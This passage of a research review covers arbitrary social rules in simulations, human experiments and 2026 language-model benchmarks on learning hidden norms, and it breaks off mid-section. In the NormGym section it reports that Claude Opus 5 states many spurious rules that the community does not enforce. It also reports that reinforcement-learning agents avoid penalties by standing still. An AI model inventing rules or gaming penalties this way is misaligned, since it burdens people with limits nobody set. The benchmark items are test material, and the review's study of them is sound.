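The best-supported part of the theory is that groups acquire arbitrary rules. No designer chose the rule about blue berries or the ban on moving while facing east, and the ban didn't need the punishment that Boyd and Richerson thought could stabilise almost anything. Whether these rules last is less certain, because the frozen classifiers helped to maintain one and nobody has tested whether the other lasts through a change of generation.

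The claim that silly rules help has not been tested in these settings. In the berry world, Köster and colleagues made the poisonous berry taboo, but a group left to itself would not know which berry to forbid. A group that picked one of the 24 colours at random would forbid the poisonous one about 4 per cent of the time. With ten random taboos the chance would be 42 per cent, but the group would also give up nine or ten harmless kinds of berry. A group that makes up many rules may therefore find a useful one by luck, and this benefit is different from practice and could be larger.

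The motive to punish also remains unexplained. Vinitsky and colleagues built it into their agents, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan left it out, and Ye and Steinhardt's prompts invited agents to report. None of the simulations shows agents learning for themselves to accept a loss in order to punish a breach that harms no one.

An experiment could put Vinitsky's agents into the world with the poisonous berry and add a few permanent members who always punish anyone who eats it. In half the groups, chosen at random, these members would also punish eating one harmless berry. The other agents would have to learn what the group forbids and how to enforce its rules. If the groups with the additional taboo still learned to avoid the poison sooner, that result would no longer depend on a program that marks violators without error.

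## Evidence from people on arbitrary rules

The simulated agents learned, followed and enforced rules for reasons their designers gave them, whereas people have their own reasons. Psychologists and economists have studied these motives separately, mostly without silly rules in mind. Their experiments suggest that people readily learn arbitrary rules and that many obey them even when nobody is watching. It is much less clear that someone who enforces a trivial rule would also enforce a serious one, as the 2018 model assumes.

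### Children who copy useless steps

When three- and four-year-olds watch an adult open a transparent puzzle box to get a reward, they copy the actions that visibly do nothing along with the useful ones. Psychologists call this over-imitation. According to *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*, researchers have found it in adults and across cultures, but not in chimpanzees, bonobos or orangutans, which skip any step they recognise as irrelevant.

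A wish to please the experimenter can't fully explain over-imitation, because *Social Learning in the Real-World* reports it in children and adults who didn't know they were in an experiment. In some experiments, children kept copying even when it put them at a disadvantage.

A child who watches an adult open a box might copy a useless step because she mistakenly believes the box won't open without it, because she wants to be like the adult, or because she thinks this is how one is supposed to open it. In the last case she has learned something close to a rule, and only a rule would give her a reason to object when somebody else leaves the step out.

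Heyes describes experiments in which three-year-olds protested when a puppet did something differently from an adult, with remarks such as "No, it does not go like this!" Butler et al. (2015) describe earlier work in which children who had only watched a knowledgeable person use an object, without being taught, protested when others used it differently. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2013) concluded that their own results favoured the rule explanation over the other two. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2015) set out an account in which children know which step opens the box but sometimes see the whole sequence as a single conventional activity. Blowing out candles is part of a birthday in the same way, even though it doesn't improve the cake.

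Mistaken beliefs about causes probably play some part too. In *The interaction of social and perceivable causal factors in shaping ‘over-imitation’*, children aged four to seven watched people open a box with either visible or hidden workings. The six- and seven-year-olds copied more when the workings were hidden, and when they knew that the demonstrator had learned the method from a teacher. Both conditions apply to a girl learning from her grandmother to put ash in maize. A protest doesn't settle the question either, because a child may correct the puppet to keep it from failing.

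Children who copy everything will inherit silly rules along with important ones, as in the by-product account. The protests also show that children start enforcing rules early, on rules whose purpose they can't know. Heyes notes that six-year-olds will also give something up to punish a person who divides things unequally between two others. But children could do all this even if silly rules had no effect on important ones.

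Heyes disputes the common view that people inherit a mental mechanism specialised for norms. She argues that people inherit general learning abilities, and that children develop the more explicit kind of thinking about rules by interacting with others. If she is right, everyday rules about greetings and table manners could give children practice in thinking about norms as well as in punishing people who break them. This idea extends her theory, and nobody has shown that silly rules give better practice than important ones.

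### How advice about a berry becomes a ban

In the berry world, a program decided which berries were taboo. In *Norms emerge through iterated learning*, Partington, Kamtekar and Nichols (2025) showed how people can create a taboo without anyone deciding on it. Their experiments used transmission chains, in which each participant learns from something an earlier participant wrote.

The first participants read about an island inhabited by blue Hibbles and yellow Glerks, where purple berries are poisonous to Glerks. Each then wrote what a Glerk parent would tell a child about the island. Each participant in the next generation read one of these messages, picked at random, and wrote their own. This continued for four generations of about 90 people each. Four other stories replaced the berries with rivers, trees, bushes and caves. The results include 1,859 people.

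Two small tendencies turned the advice into a ban. Writers left out the reason to keep the message short, and readers who saw only "Don't eat the purple berries" tended to take it as a prohibition. Once lost, the reason is hard to recover, because someone who never heard of the poison can't pass it on. On a scale from 1 to 6, people who read the original stories agreed that the action was forbidden at an average of 3.48, compared with 4.32 in the fourth generation. Agreement that Glerks are punished for it rose from 3.21 to 3.82.

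Those shifts are modest, and the rule still protects Glerks from poison. Two variations come closer to showing how a silly rule begins. In one, the first generation read only that Glerks dislike purple berries because they find them "icky". Later generations increasingly thought the berries were forbidden and dangerous, and the average rating for "unsafe" rose from 2.68 to 4.62. In the other, the berries were unsafe for Hibbles but not for Glerks. The share of messages that simply told Glerk children not to eat the berries rose from 9 per cent at first to 44 per cent by the fourth generation. Glerks who followed that instruction would avoid a food that was harmful only to Hibbles.

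The ban was still weak in this last variation. Agreement that the berries were forbidden to Glerks started at 1.39 and rose by about 0.63 per generation, so it would have reached roughly 3.3 by the fourth generation, just below the middle of the scale.

Partington and colleagues also started a chain with only the ban and no reason for it. The ban survived, though the share of messages that gave it without a reason fell from 91 to 63 per cent. Some participants inferred a reason from the ban and told the next generation that the berries were dangerous. People could plausibly come to take a silly rule seriously in this way, because the reason they are given makes it seem sensible.

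The experiments measured only what people wrote and believed about imaginary creatures. Nobody punished anyone, and each learner received a single message and could not ask why. Children constantly ask why, and they can see whether anyone falls ill. All the participants were English-speaking adults in the United States. Chains like these explain where a rule comes from, but not whether anyone would make a sacrifice to enforce it.

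### Obeying a rule that nobody enforces

Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025), in *Why people follow rules*, measured how many people obey a pointless rule when disobeying is safe and profitable. Participants moved a circle across a screen, past a red traffic light, to a finishing line. They started with 20 units of money, worth a dollar in all, and lost one every second. The instructions explained that the fastest route earned the most, but that the rule was to wait until the light turned green, which took 12 seconds.

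Of 7,732 online participants, 65.6 per cent waited at the traffic light, giving up about half of what they could have earned. Participants acted alone and anonymously, and jumping the light hurt nobody. When participants first had to answer questions about how the payments worked, 57.8 per cent waited, so some of those who waited without being asked had probably not thought about the money. Familiarity with real traffic lights explains little of the waiting, since 59.7 per cent of 1,251 people waited in a version that replaced the light with a grey area and a cross.

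Some people waited at the light out of respect for the rule itself, and others because of what they believed about other people. Gächter and colleagues asked separate participants whether they would obey if various shares of people obeyed, or disapproved of disobeying. About 23 per cent said they would obey whatever others did or thought, and about 30 per cent said they would obey if enough others did. Of 99 people who only read the instructions, about 90 per cent thought others would consider jumping the light inappropriate, even though the rule was pointless.

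To compare these motives with punishment, Gächter and colleagues added further reasons for waiting one at a time, each on top of the last.

| Reason added | Share who waited |
|---|---|
| None | 55% |
| Jumping the light cancels a $1 donation to the Red Cross | 61% |
| Jumping also carries a 10% chance of losing all earnings | 62% |
| The chance of losing all earnings is 90% | 78% |

Since waiting used up about half of a participant's possible earnings, jumping the light earned more on average unless the chance of punishment was above about a half. Henrich and Boyd's condition, taken alone, would predict that nobody waits when that chance is 10 per cent and everybody waits when it is 90 per cent. As the condition predicts, the threat raised compliance only once it was large enough to make waiting the better-paid choice. But compliance was already 62 per cent without the threat, which added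 16 percentage points.

This makes silly rules easier to explain. In the village with the black funeral cloth, people stopped making it once there were fewer than about ten enforcers. If the villagers were like these participants, many would keep making it for a while with no enforcers, though it is unclear how long. In a further experiment, participants watched up to six others cross the screen before them. Among people taking a second turn alone, 77 per cent waited. Seeing even one person jump the light lowered the rate by about eight points in groups of two or more, and when all six jumped, 55 per cent waited. Watching others obey made no significant difference. People who had seen violations were also more likely to jump the light later, when they were alone.

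The comparison with a village is loose. At most about 60 cents was at stake, rather than five hours of dyeing, and the participants were mostly American online workers whom Gächter and colleagues recruited between 2014 and 2018. An experimenter stated the rule, and some people may have guessed that he had a reason for wanting them to wait. Gächter and colleagues reply that all rules make demands. That is fair for laws and regulations, but no one in the experimenter's position sets a norm among neighbours. The experiments were not preregistered, although laboratories in Nottingham and Berlin and several other online samples gave similar rates, between 53 and 60 per cent.

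The table also shows that a newcomer could learn little about enforcement by watching people obey. Obedience was 78 per cent under strong punishment and 62 per cent under weak, so seeing one person obey raises the odds of strong enforcement by a factor of only about 1.3. If a rule was strongly enforced, a newcomer who started with even odds would have to watch about fifty people, on average, to become 95 per cent sure of it, though she would learn far more from seeing a single scolding.

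### Does enforcement carry over from one rule to another?

*Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* provides the most direct evidence on whether a willingness to punish extends to new violations. The researchers asked 314 adults in Quebec how they would react to 17 everyday violations, such as swearing at a children's daycare. They could do nothing, gossip about the person, avoid the person or make a derogatory remark. The participants then guessed how an earlier participant had reacted to each of 22 new violations, and saw the real answer after each guess. The researchers had selected these answers so that one group saw mostly gossip, another mostly avoidance and another mostly confrontation. Finally, everyone judged the original 17 violations again.

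At the start, people chose to do nothing 73 per cent of the time. Afterwards they punished more and favoured the kind of punishment they had watched. For a typical participant judging a moderately inappropriate act, the estimated chance of choosing gossip rose from 2.6 to 6.0 per cent in the group that had watched gossip, and by about one percentage point in the other two groups. Avoidance and confrontation followed the same pattern more weakly, with confrontation rising only from 1.0 to 1.6 per cent among people who had watched it.

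Since the violations they watched were different from those they judged, participants must have learned something general about how people in that community react. This gives some support to the idea that practice or observation with one rule helps with others. But none of the three groups saw a community where people mostly did nothing, so the general increase could partly come from answering the same questions twice. That can't explain why people favoured the kind of punishment they had seen. The reactions were also hypothetical, 293 of the 314 participants were women, and the researchers did not separate arbitrary rules from rules that protect someone. People may generalise from swearing to queue-jumping but not from an arbitrary rule about hats to a rule against theft.

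Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach (2016) ran field experiments on real encounters between strangers, reported in *Altruistic punishment does not increase with the severity of norm violations*. Bystanders did not punish serious violations more than mild ones, either by confronting the violator or by withholding help later. Bystanders worried more about retaliation when the violation was serious.

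This finding could count for or against silly rules. If bystanders react at about the same rate to small and large wrongs, their reactions to small ones are a reasonable guide to how many neighbours would respond to a large one. But a reaction that stops a man wearing white to a funeral may not stop a thief, who has more to gain. A newcomer could correctly learn that most of her neighbours would object to theft and still be wrong to feel safe.

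Effort also complicates the comparison. Bone and colleagues suggest that people who seem to punish behaviour because it is unusual may really do so because punishing something rare takes less effort than punishing something common. A silly rule that nearly everyone follows is easy to enforce for the same reason, so the people who enforce it may not be willing to do anything that takes more effort.

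There is better evidence that obedience carries over to other situations. Gächter and colleagues report that people who waited at the red light were also more likely to cooperate in a separate game when others did. In a similar task, where the rule was to put balls into the bucket that paid less, people behaved much the same way a month later. Someone who keeps a pointless rule is somewhat more likely to be a good partner when more is at stake. A trader could use this to decide whom to trust, and it fits the theory that silly rules are signs of membership at least as well as it fits the theory about enforcement.

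A newcomer who sees one neighbour scold someone also has to decide whether the scolding reflects the whole village or only that neighbour. Hertz (2021) studied this kind of judgement in *Learning how to behave*. He had 276 people play an online game in which they collected stars alongside three programmed players, and anyone could "zap" anyone else. For some participants a zap put the target out of play for three turns, and for others it gave the target a small bonus.

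People zapped more when the programmed players did. They adjusted again when a new set of players behaved differently, except when a group that harmed others was replaced by one that held back. Hertz fitted learning models to people's choices and found that they learned faster from others' actions than from others' inaction. They were also quicker to attribute harmful acts than helpful ones to the whole group. Nobody punished anybody for breaking a rule, so the programmed players' behavior showed only what was usual in their group.

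If people learn about enforcement in the same way, they will tend to overestimate how common it is, because a scolding is an act and a failure to scold is an omission. If a newcomer learns twice as fast from seeing someone scold as from seeing someone let a breach pass, then in a village where 40 per cent of people scold, her estimate would settle at around 57 per cent. She would conclude that she should stay, whereas the simulated members in the 2018 model, who weigh both observations equally, would learn that they should leave. The factor of two is invented for illustration, and Hertz did not study enforcement, but the example shows how she could be confidently wrong even after seeing a great deal of evidence.

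All of this assumes that ordinary people punish breaches that don't affect them. *Human and nonhuman norms* describes considerable disagreement about how much they do so outside economic games and outside Western, educated and rich societies. Quebec is one of those societies, and the participants there mostly chose to do nothing.

### Punishment that makes a group poorer

Boyd and Richerson argued in 1992 that punishment could sustain almost any behaviour. *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* (Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues, 2017) tested this with 232 students in Australia, who played 20 rounds in groups of four. In each round, every member received 30 units and could put up to 20 into a common pot. In the harmful version of the game, each unit in the pot paid 0.2 units to every member, so the group got back 0.8 units for every unit it put in and did best when nobody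 contributed.

Without punishment, members contributed 0.7 units a round on average. When they could pay one unit to take three from another member, they contributed 3.4. People who contributed more than the others did most of the punishing, and people who contributed less received most of it. Members said they punished mainly for fairness and to raise contributions.

Abbink and colleagues report that members of the groups with punishment earned 10.8 units less over the game, before counting what they spent on punishment. This equals the waste from their additional contributions, since they contributed 2.7 more units a round for 20 rounds and each unit lost a fifth of its value. These groups also handed out an average of 39 penalty points in the first 19 rounds. Each point cost the punisher one unit and the target three, so the four members lost an average of 39 units each, more than three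 times the waste from the additional contributions. A few harsh groups raised the average, and in the median group the loss from punishment was 12 units each. The average loss from punishment was about 6 or 7 per cent of the 600 units each member received, which is small enough for a real group to live with for a long time.

Contributing was wasteful in this experiment, because a contributor gave up 0.8 units and the other three members gained only 0.6 between them. The rule was still not silly in the strict sense, since obeying it benefited others. The punishers also had a stake in it, because each of them lost a little when another member kept his money. The students probably brought a familiar norm of sharing into a game where it did harm. The experiment therefore supports Boyd and Richerson's claim about harmful norms, but provides little evidence on whether people would pay to enforce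 a rule that benefits nobody.

A second experiment by Abbink and colleagues asked 115 other people to judge how appropriate each level of contribution was, and paid them for matching the most common answer. More than half said that contributing nothing was very inappropriate. Among the 30 who had read the record of a group that could punish, those who read about more punishment judged non-contributors more harshly (rank correlation −0.67). This fits the idea that people infer a group's norms from what it punishes. But the readers also saw the groups' contributions, which may have been higher in groups that punished more.

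Kamijo, Kira and Nitta (2020), in *Even Bad Social Norms Promote Positive Interactions*, came closer to asking whether a wasteful norm has useful side effects. They ran the same kind of game with 132 students in Japan, but players kept the same identity throughout, so they could remember who had done what. After each round, some groups could spend 4 points to take 12 from another member, some could spend 4 to give another member 12, and some could do both. Rewards significantly raised contributions to the wasteful pot, but the effect of punishment was not significant. With only 33 groups, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of punishment.

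Groups with rewards also ended up richer. Members earned 40.6 points a round with rewards alone and 29.2 with neither option. Kamijo and colleagues suggest that people keep up bad norms because they look forward to the friendly exchanges that follow, and warn policymakers that abolishing such a norm could damage those exchanges.

Their own results give some reason to doubt the warning. The whole gain came from the rewards, each of which created 8 points. No group had rewards without the wasteful pot, so it isn't clear that the pot was needed. In a follow-up with 116 students, Kamijo and colleagues stressed to some groups that every contribution made the group poorer. Among groups with both the pot and rewards, this reduced the average contribution by a third, from 13.95 to 9.30. The number of rewards hardly changed, at 1.42 and 1.40 per member a round, and earnings were slightly higher, at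 36.5 points against 35.5. There were only eight groups in each condition, so the comparison is rough.

### An experiment on silly rules in human groups

None of these experiments tested whether giving a group a pointless rule alongside a useful one makes it enforce the useful one better. Such an experiment is feasible with existing methods.

Groups of eight strangers could play 40 rounds online for money. In about one round in ten, one member could steal from another, and the theft would destroy half of what it took. Only bystanders could fine the thief, at their own expense. All members would also choose a coloured badge before each round. In some groups, chosen at random, the instructions would require a green badge, and bystanders could fine anyone wearing another colour. The badge colour itself would not affect anyone's earnings. Other groups would have eight such rules, to test whether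 a long list helps. The researchers would compare how many thieves the bystanders fined, how many thefts occurred and what each group earned after fines.

Two further conditions could separate the effects of information and practice. In one, members would see people fined for wrong badges in a computer-run community but could not fine anyone themselves, so they could learn how many people there enforce rules without practising enforcement. In the other, they would fine people for wrong badges in private, so they would practise without learning anything about their neighbours. Halfway through, newcomers who had seen only badge enforcement could bet money on how many bystanders would fine the next thief. If they bet no more accurately than newcomers who had seen nothing, enforcement of the silly rule would not be a useful guide to enforcement of the important one.

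The experiment would have to be larger than the laboratory games so far. Suppose that silly rules raised the share of bystanders who fine a thief from 40 to 60 per cent. If participants were independent, about 94 in each condition would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting this. But members of a group influence one another. If a fifth of the variation lay between groups, each condition would need about 28 groups of eight. Abbink and colleagues had 14 or 15 groups of four in each condition, and Kamijo and colleagues had between six and nine.

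## Tests of language models on hidden arbitrary norms

Researchers also use silly rules to test language models. A model's training data covers most human customs, so behaving well at a funeral doesn't show that the model could learn a community's manners by watching. But if the members of a group end every message with the made-up word "klomble", a model that starts doing the same must have learned it from them. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) argues more generally that when an agent improves at a familiar task, nobody can tell whether it learned something new or recalled something from its training.

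Two teams, both mostly at Johns Hopkins University, published tests built on this idea in 2026. The tests measure normative competence, the ability to learn through interaction which norms a community enforces and to act on them. Gillian Hadfield and Seokhyun Baek co-wrote both studies, so the two are not fully independent.

### A debate with an unstated entry rule

In *Reading the Room*, Andrea Wynn and colleagues placed a newcomer, Google's small model Gemma 3 4B, in a group with two members that ran on OpenAI's small model GPT-5 Nano. The group debated difficult exam questions over three rounds. Each member answered the question, read the others' answers and reasoning, and then revised its own answer. The newcomer got more questions right when it could see the others' reasoning.

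The two established members follow a norm that the newcomer doesn't know. They share their reasoning if the newcomer's last message followed the norm, and otherwise reply only "No response." Wynn and colleagues chose this reply because people often enforce norms by silence or avoidance, without explaining what the offender did wrong.

Wynn and colleagues took 38 of their 48 norms from a published set of instructions for testing models, such as including a dagger symbol, starting with a greeting or using the word "true" exactly twice. The other ten use invented words, such as writing "drendal" in place of "and". A model may well have seen the published instructions in training, but that could not reveal which one this group enforces.

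In some rounds the newcomer only watches the others debate. It watches at the start of the first of 50 questions, then less and less often, and by the last question it always takes part.

As a baseline, the newcomer received no help except a record of its last ten debates. It hardly ever followed the norm, and its accuracy on the exam questions stayed below 30 per cent. Claude Sonnet, a much stronger model, followed the norm about as rarely when it took the newcomer's place.

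However, the baseline newcomer wasn't told to look for a rule. Its prompt said that if others avoided discussion, it must find constructive ways to re-establish dialogue. A newcomer following that advice might become more polite or persuasive and never try adding a dagger. The failure therefore shows that these models didn't start looking for a hidden norm on their own, but not that they were unable to find one.

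### Add-on modules that look for the norm

Wynn and colleagues then gave the newcomer a normative module, a separate component that rewrites its draft messages to fit the group's norm. The idea goes back to *Normative Modules* (2024), which simulated a community with one or more institutions that announced rules, as the Lawspeaker did in Iceland. Agents with a module were quicker to identify which institution the others obeyed and better at ignoring one that nobody obeyed. No institution announces rules in the debate, so the module has to work out the norm itself.

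Suppose the group requires a lightning-bolt emoji in every message. The four modules would look for this rule in different ways:

- Direct Edit shows a model several past debates and asks it to edit the newcomer's draft to match how the others communicate. It never states a rule.
- Infer + Edit first asks the model to describe the group's criteria in a sentence or two, then asks it to edit the draft to meet them.
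- The Contrastive module compares the members' messages with newcomer messages that met with a refusal, and asks for the simplest rule that separates them. After later debates it checks this rule against the transcripts and revises it.
- The Theory of Mind module makes five calls to the model after each debate. It lists what the members' messages have that the newcomer's lack, states its own best guess and what it is unsure of, estimates what each of the two members takes the norm to be, and combines all this into a new guess.

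The module can run on a different model from the newcomer, and this choice made a large difference. Averaged over modules, the newcomer followed the norm 69 per cent of the time with Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model that Wynn and colleagues used in the modules, and about 35 per cent with GPT-5 Nano or Qwen3 8B. Infer + Edit depended on the model most, as a weak model that writes down the wrong rule will keep applying it. With this module, the newcomer followed the norm 63 per cent of the time with Gemma and 6 per cent with Qwen.

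Direct Edit did best overall, at 61 per cent. In a small comparison with six norms, giving the Theory of Mind module an extra layer, which estimated what the members thought of the newcomer, raised the rate only from 20.0 to 21.1 per cent and increased the calls per debate from five to seven.

A separate reasoning component also helps with hidden rules that don't involve people. In *Test-Time Deep Thinking to Explore Implicit Rules*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) added a "thinker" that uses an agent's history to infer the hidden constraints of its environment. This raised scores on five text-based tasks by an average of 14 to 19 points.

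Some of the modules' failures may come from their instructions. The Theory of Mind prompts rule out norms about message length, although four of the 48 norms set a number of words or paragraphs, a problem Wynn and colleagues acknowledge. The Contrastive module's editing prompt allows only plain text with no special characters, yet 16 of the norms require a symbol or an emoji. That module scored exactly zero on many combinations of norm and model, and the prompt could explain some of those zeros.

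### Which norms the models could follow

The newcomer did best with norms that it could satisfy by adding one thing to a finished message.

| Type of norm | Example | Average rate of following |
|---|---|---|
| Insert a symbol, emoji or fixed phrase | Include a check mark | 61% |
| Put an invented word in a set place | Begin with "gramblix" | about 45% |
| Use a word at least so many times | "correct" at least twice | 42% |
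| Control the whole message | Fewer than 30 words | 32% |
| Replace a word throughout | "drendal" for "and" | 30% |
| Use a word an exact number of times | "true" exactly twice | 17% |

These rates depend on both finding the norm and following it. Models are often poor at counting their own words, so a module could work out that "true" must appear exactly twice and still miscount. A model could also satisfy a norm without having learned it. Many models write at least three paragraphs anyway, and the norm requiring this has the highest rate in the paper's list of individual norms.

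Nearly identical norms could also produce very different results. With Qwen in the Direct Edit module, the newcomer followed a rule to begin its messages with "gramblix" 62 per cent of the time, but followed the same rule with "zorbax" only 2 per cent of the time. A general ability to learn norms should not depend on which nonsense word the group uses.

The averages also cover the whole run, including early debates in which the newcomer had seen too little to know the rule, so they understate what it could do by the end. But they would be too high if Wynn and colleagues dropped norms that hardly any newcomer followed. Wynn and colleagues describe their 48 norms as a random sample, but the paper's list of results by norm has 71 entries, and newcomers followed 20 of the 23 additional norms less than a tenth of the time. A random 48 of the 71 would include about 14 of the 21 hardest norms, but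 the 48 include only one. The additional entries may instead come from unfinished runs.

### Copying quirks along with the norm

In a harder version, the established members also had personal habits that the group did not enforce. For example, one member might always use a star symbol, but no one would refuse to answer a message without one. A competent newcomer should adopt the norm but not the habits.

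The newcomers copied both. The better a combination of module and model followed the norm, the more it copied the quirks, and many combinations copied quirks more often than they followed the norm. In one case the norm was to include a lightning bolt, but the Theory of Mind module wrote a rule that also required a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". The two modules designed to attend to refusals, Contrastive and Theory of Mind, copied somewhat less.

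Comparing the two rates is a little unfair, because a message counts as over-imitation if it copies any one of several quirks. With three quirks, a newcomer that copied each independently 40 per cent of the time would over-imitate in 78 per cent of its messages.

Copying everything is also a reasonable policy when the extra elements do no harm. The newcomer gets in as long as its message contains the lightning bolt, even if it also contains a star. It is in much the same position as the cook with her ash, except that it would learn in the next round whether an omission mattered. If it left out one of the four elements at a time, four rounds would be enough to identify the norm, and only one of them would end in "No response." The modules' prompts never suggest such an experiment. Wynn and colleagues propose that future systems should evaluate whether the group would still have refused a message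 without a given feature.

To make copying harder, they then limited the newcomer to 200 words per message, telling both it and its module about the limit. The members' new habits took many words, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet, setting out at least twelve numbered steps, or writing an alliterative sentence for every letter from A to Z. A fourteen-line sonnet takes around 110 words, which leaves less than half the limit for the answer and the norm.

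The newcomers got fewer questions right and followed the norm less often with nearly every module and model. With Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model, both rates fell by more than half. In a study that Wynn and colleagues cite, preschoolers copied fewer unnecessary actions when copying had a downside for them.

Wynn and colleagues conclude that what looked like norm learning was indiscriminate imitation. The success of Direct Edit, whose prompt asks only for imitation, fits that conclusion. But long habits such as writing a sonnet also make a single lightning bolt harder to notice in the transcripts, which may explain some of the drop. Several of the habits, such as bulleted reasoning and labelled sections, also look like good practice for an exam question, so a newcomer that copied them may have been trying to answer better. The newcomer was a small model helped by small and medium-sized models,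 so the result doesn't show that the largest models would copy as freely.

### Fifty unwritten rules in ten public places

*NormGym*, by Binze Li, Zihuan Zhang and colleagues, tests larger models in a setting where they can watch other agents move about. Simple grids represent ten public places, such as a café, a bank and a library. The model plays a newcomer with two errands to do in order, such as reaching the counter and then leaving. A planning program controls five to nine other agents, who wear orange, green or blue shirts and have their own errands.

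One norm applies to every agent. Agents are physically able to break it, but a violator appears with a red cross for one step and loses 20 points, twice what an errand is worth. At least one agent ignores the norm during the learning period, so the newcomer can see another agent get a red cross.

The newcomer spends 200 steps in the café. At every step it chooses a move and writes down its current guess at the norm, with a confidence score. Unlike the baseline newcomer in the debate, it knows it must infer the group's norm. Its last guess then stays fixed for three new episodes in the café and three in a place it hasn't seen. Joint success in an episode means completing both errands without a violation.

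Li and colleagues set up the tests so that a newcomer can't comply by accident. If the norm forbids leaving by the bottom door, the newcomer's seat is near that door, so the shortest way out breaks the norm. A planning program that ignored the norm completed all its errands but had a joint success rate of zero.

The 50 norms fall into four families. The table shows joint success in the café for the three strongest models, for GPT-5.6 Sol when it knew the norm from the start, and for the best human participants.

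| Family | Example | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Sol, told the norm | Best person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access (12 norms) | Nobody may leave by the bottom door | 69.4% | 69.4% | 36.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Procedure (11) | Move only on even-numbered turns | 48.5% | 45.5% | 0% | 84.8% | 100% |
| Coordination (16) | The queue goes one step left, then straight back | 66.7% | 20.8% | 37.5% | 91.7% | 88% |
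| Allocation (11) | Orange shirts leave by the left door, green by the bottom, blue by the right | 30.3% | 48.5% | 15.2% | 84.8% | 67% |
| All | | 55.3% | 44.0% | 24.0% | 90.7% | 88% |

Opus 5 and Sol did almost as well in unfamiliar places, scoring 51.3 and 40.7 per cent, so they had evidently learned rules that applied beyond the café's floor plan. Four smaller open models scored between 0 and 3.3 per cent, but they also failed to complete many of their errands, so their scores are weak evidence about norms.

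Most of Sol's failures came from not knowing the norm. It failed 56 per cent of the time when it had to find the norm and 9 per cent when it already knew it.

The ranking of the top two models, Opus 5 and Sol, is uncertain. Each model went through one learning period per norm, and the three café episodes all tested the same final guess. If a guess usually passed or failed all three, each score would rest on about 50 independent trials and have a standard error of about seven points. The 11-point gap between Opus 5 and Sol could then easily be due to chance, although the gap between Opus 5 and Gemini could not.

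Li and colleagues also trained simpler agents by reinforcement learning, for a million steps on each norm. Without penalties, one of these agents completed every errand in the café but seldom complied with the norm. With penalties, it waited on 55 per cent of its steps and completed only about a tenth of its errands. An agent that hasn't learned the norm can avoid sanctions by standing still, so the benchmark counts only episodes where the agent also completed its errand.

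### How good are people at this?

The human score of 88 per cent, which makes the models look much worse than people, counts only the best participant on each norm. Fifty people recruited online each attempted two of 25 norms, so four people attempted each one if the norms were shared out evenly. Li and colleagues used the best scores to check that people could solve the tasks, and they say they were not trying to estimate average ability.

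As a rough calculation, suppose every participant had the same chance p of mastering any norm. The chance that at least one of four people masters it is 1 − (1 − p)⁴, which equals the published 88 per cent when p is about 41 per cent. On that assumption, the average participant would have done worse than Opus 5 and about as well as Sol. Some norms are harder than others, so the true average could be higher or lower, but the published figure is not enough to show that people beat the best models.

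A fair comparison would report the average person, or give each model four attempts at every norm and keep the best.

### One wrong guess from step 40 to step 96

Li and colleagues follow Sol through one learning period. By step 40, it had settled on the guess that agents must not move within six squares of an agent from another group. Over the next 56 steps, other agents made 173 such moves, and none of them got a red cross. Every violation in NormGym brings an immediate sanction, so a single unpunished move was enough to refute the guess. Sol kept the guess until step 96, when one of its own moves got a red cross.

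The models' stated guesses about the norm improved most after their own violations, less after they saw somebody else's, and hardly at all after they saw others behave acceptably. Most of the improvement came in the first 50 steps, after which the models kept breaking the norm but learned little more from doing so. Human participants said they relied mainly on watching others, or on both watching others and their own mistakes.

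Li and colleagues conclude that current models are poor at learning from what happens to others, but the game's memory makes such learning harder. According to the published prompts, the model receives a written record of its last ten steps, including where everyone stood and whether the model itself broke the norm, and a list of up to five earlier steps where it broke the norm. Another agent's violation appears only as a red cross in the current picture, so one step later the model has no record of it unless it mentioned the violation in its reasoning. The paper's main text describes the memory as a record of observed violations, but the prompt template has a place only for the model's own.

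The difference between learning from one's own and others' sanctions may therefore come partly from what the prompt preserves. Adding other agents' red crosses to the written record would be a simple way to test this. Their absence from the record would not fully explain Sol's failure, because every step contained three refuting moves, so Sol had little need for a record of earlier steps.

Li and colleagues had Sol score all 70,000 guesses on a scale from 1 to 7. The guesses came from seven models, including Sol itself, over 50 norms and 200 steps. Thirty people reviewed a sample of 300 scores and agreed or strongly agreed with 70 per cent of them and disagreed with 14 per cent.

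### Norms that nobody enforces

The final guesses also contained rules that did not exist. Opus 5 often listed four or more rules for a community that had one. Of the rules it stated, 43 per cent were spurious and another 29 per cent only repeated information from its instructions, such as avoiding collisions. In one community, where the queue bent to the left, it described the queue correctly but also listed a prescribed exit route and several areas to keep out of. Sol stated fewer rules, and about a third of them were at least partly correct.

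Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's simulated learner had the same weakness, although it used explicit probabilities and no language model. An unnecessary rule does little harm in NormGym, where a newcomer loses only a tenth of a point for each step of a detour. That may be why Opus 5 had the highest joint success rate despite having so many spurious rules. Over a longer stay, a newcomer that believed in ten rules instead of one would waste much more effort and might correct people who had done nothing wrong.

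The two studies seem to disagree about whether models merely imitate other agents. Li and colleagues tested Sol on eight norms it had mastered, but gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit, such as always leaving by the same door or waiting after every move. Sol still scored 100 per cent on six of the norms. Its scores fell on the other two, which concerned forbidden doors, and in one of those cases it mistook the others' pauses for queueing and giving way. It never named the irrelevant habit as the norm. Li and colleagues infer that imitation does not generally explain Sol's success.

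This conflicts with the debate study less than it seems to. Wynn and colleagues counted any copied quirk as a failure, but in NormGym a newcomer that needlessly pauses after every move doesn't lower joint success as long as it finishes its errands. Li and colleagues also tested only norms that were already easy for Sol, which is a far stronger model than those in the debate. Sol is probably better at telling a norm from a habit, but neither study tested the same model on both kinds of question.

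A language model's behavior and its stated expectations can also change at different speeds. Muralidharan and colleagues had language models play a public goods game in groups, which they disrupted partway through. The agents' stated expectations recovered faster than their contributions did, so a test that measured only one would have given the wrong time for the group's recovery. NormGym measures both, which makes it the better test of normative competence.

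### Training a model to infer norms

Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model, to see whether practice would help. They trained it on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17, one family at a time. In one exercise the model picked the right norm from a list, in another it chose a move that complied, and in a third it judged whether another agent's move broke the norm. A fourth exercise combined choosing and judging.

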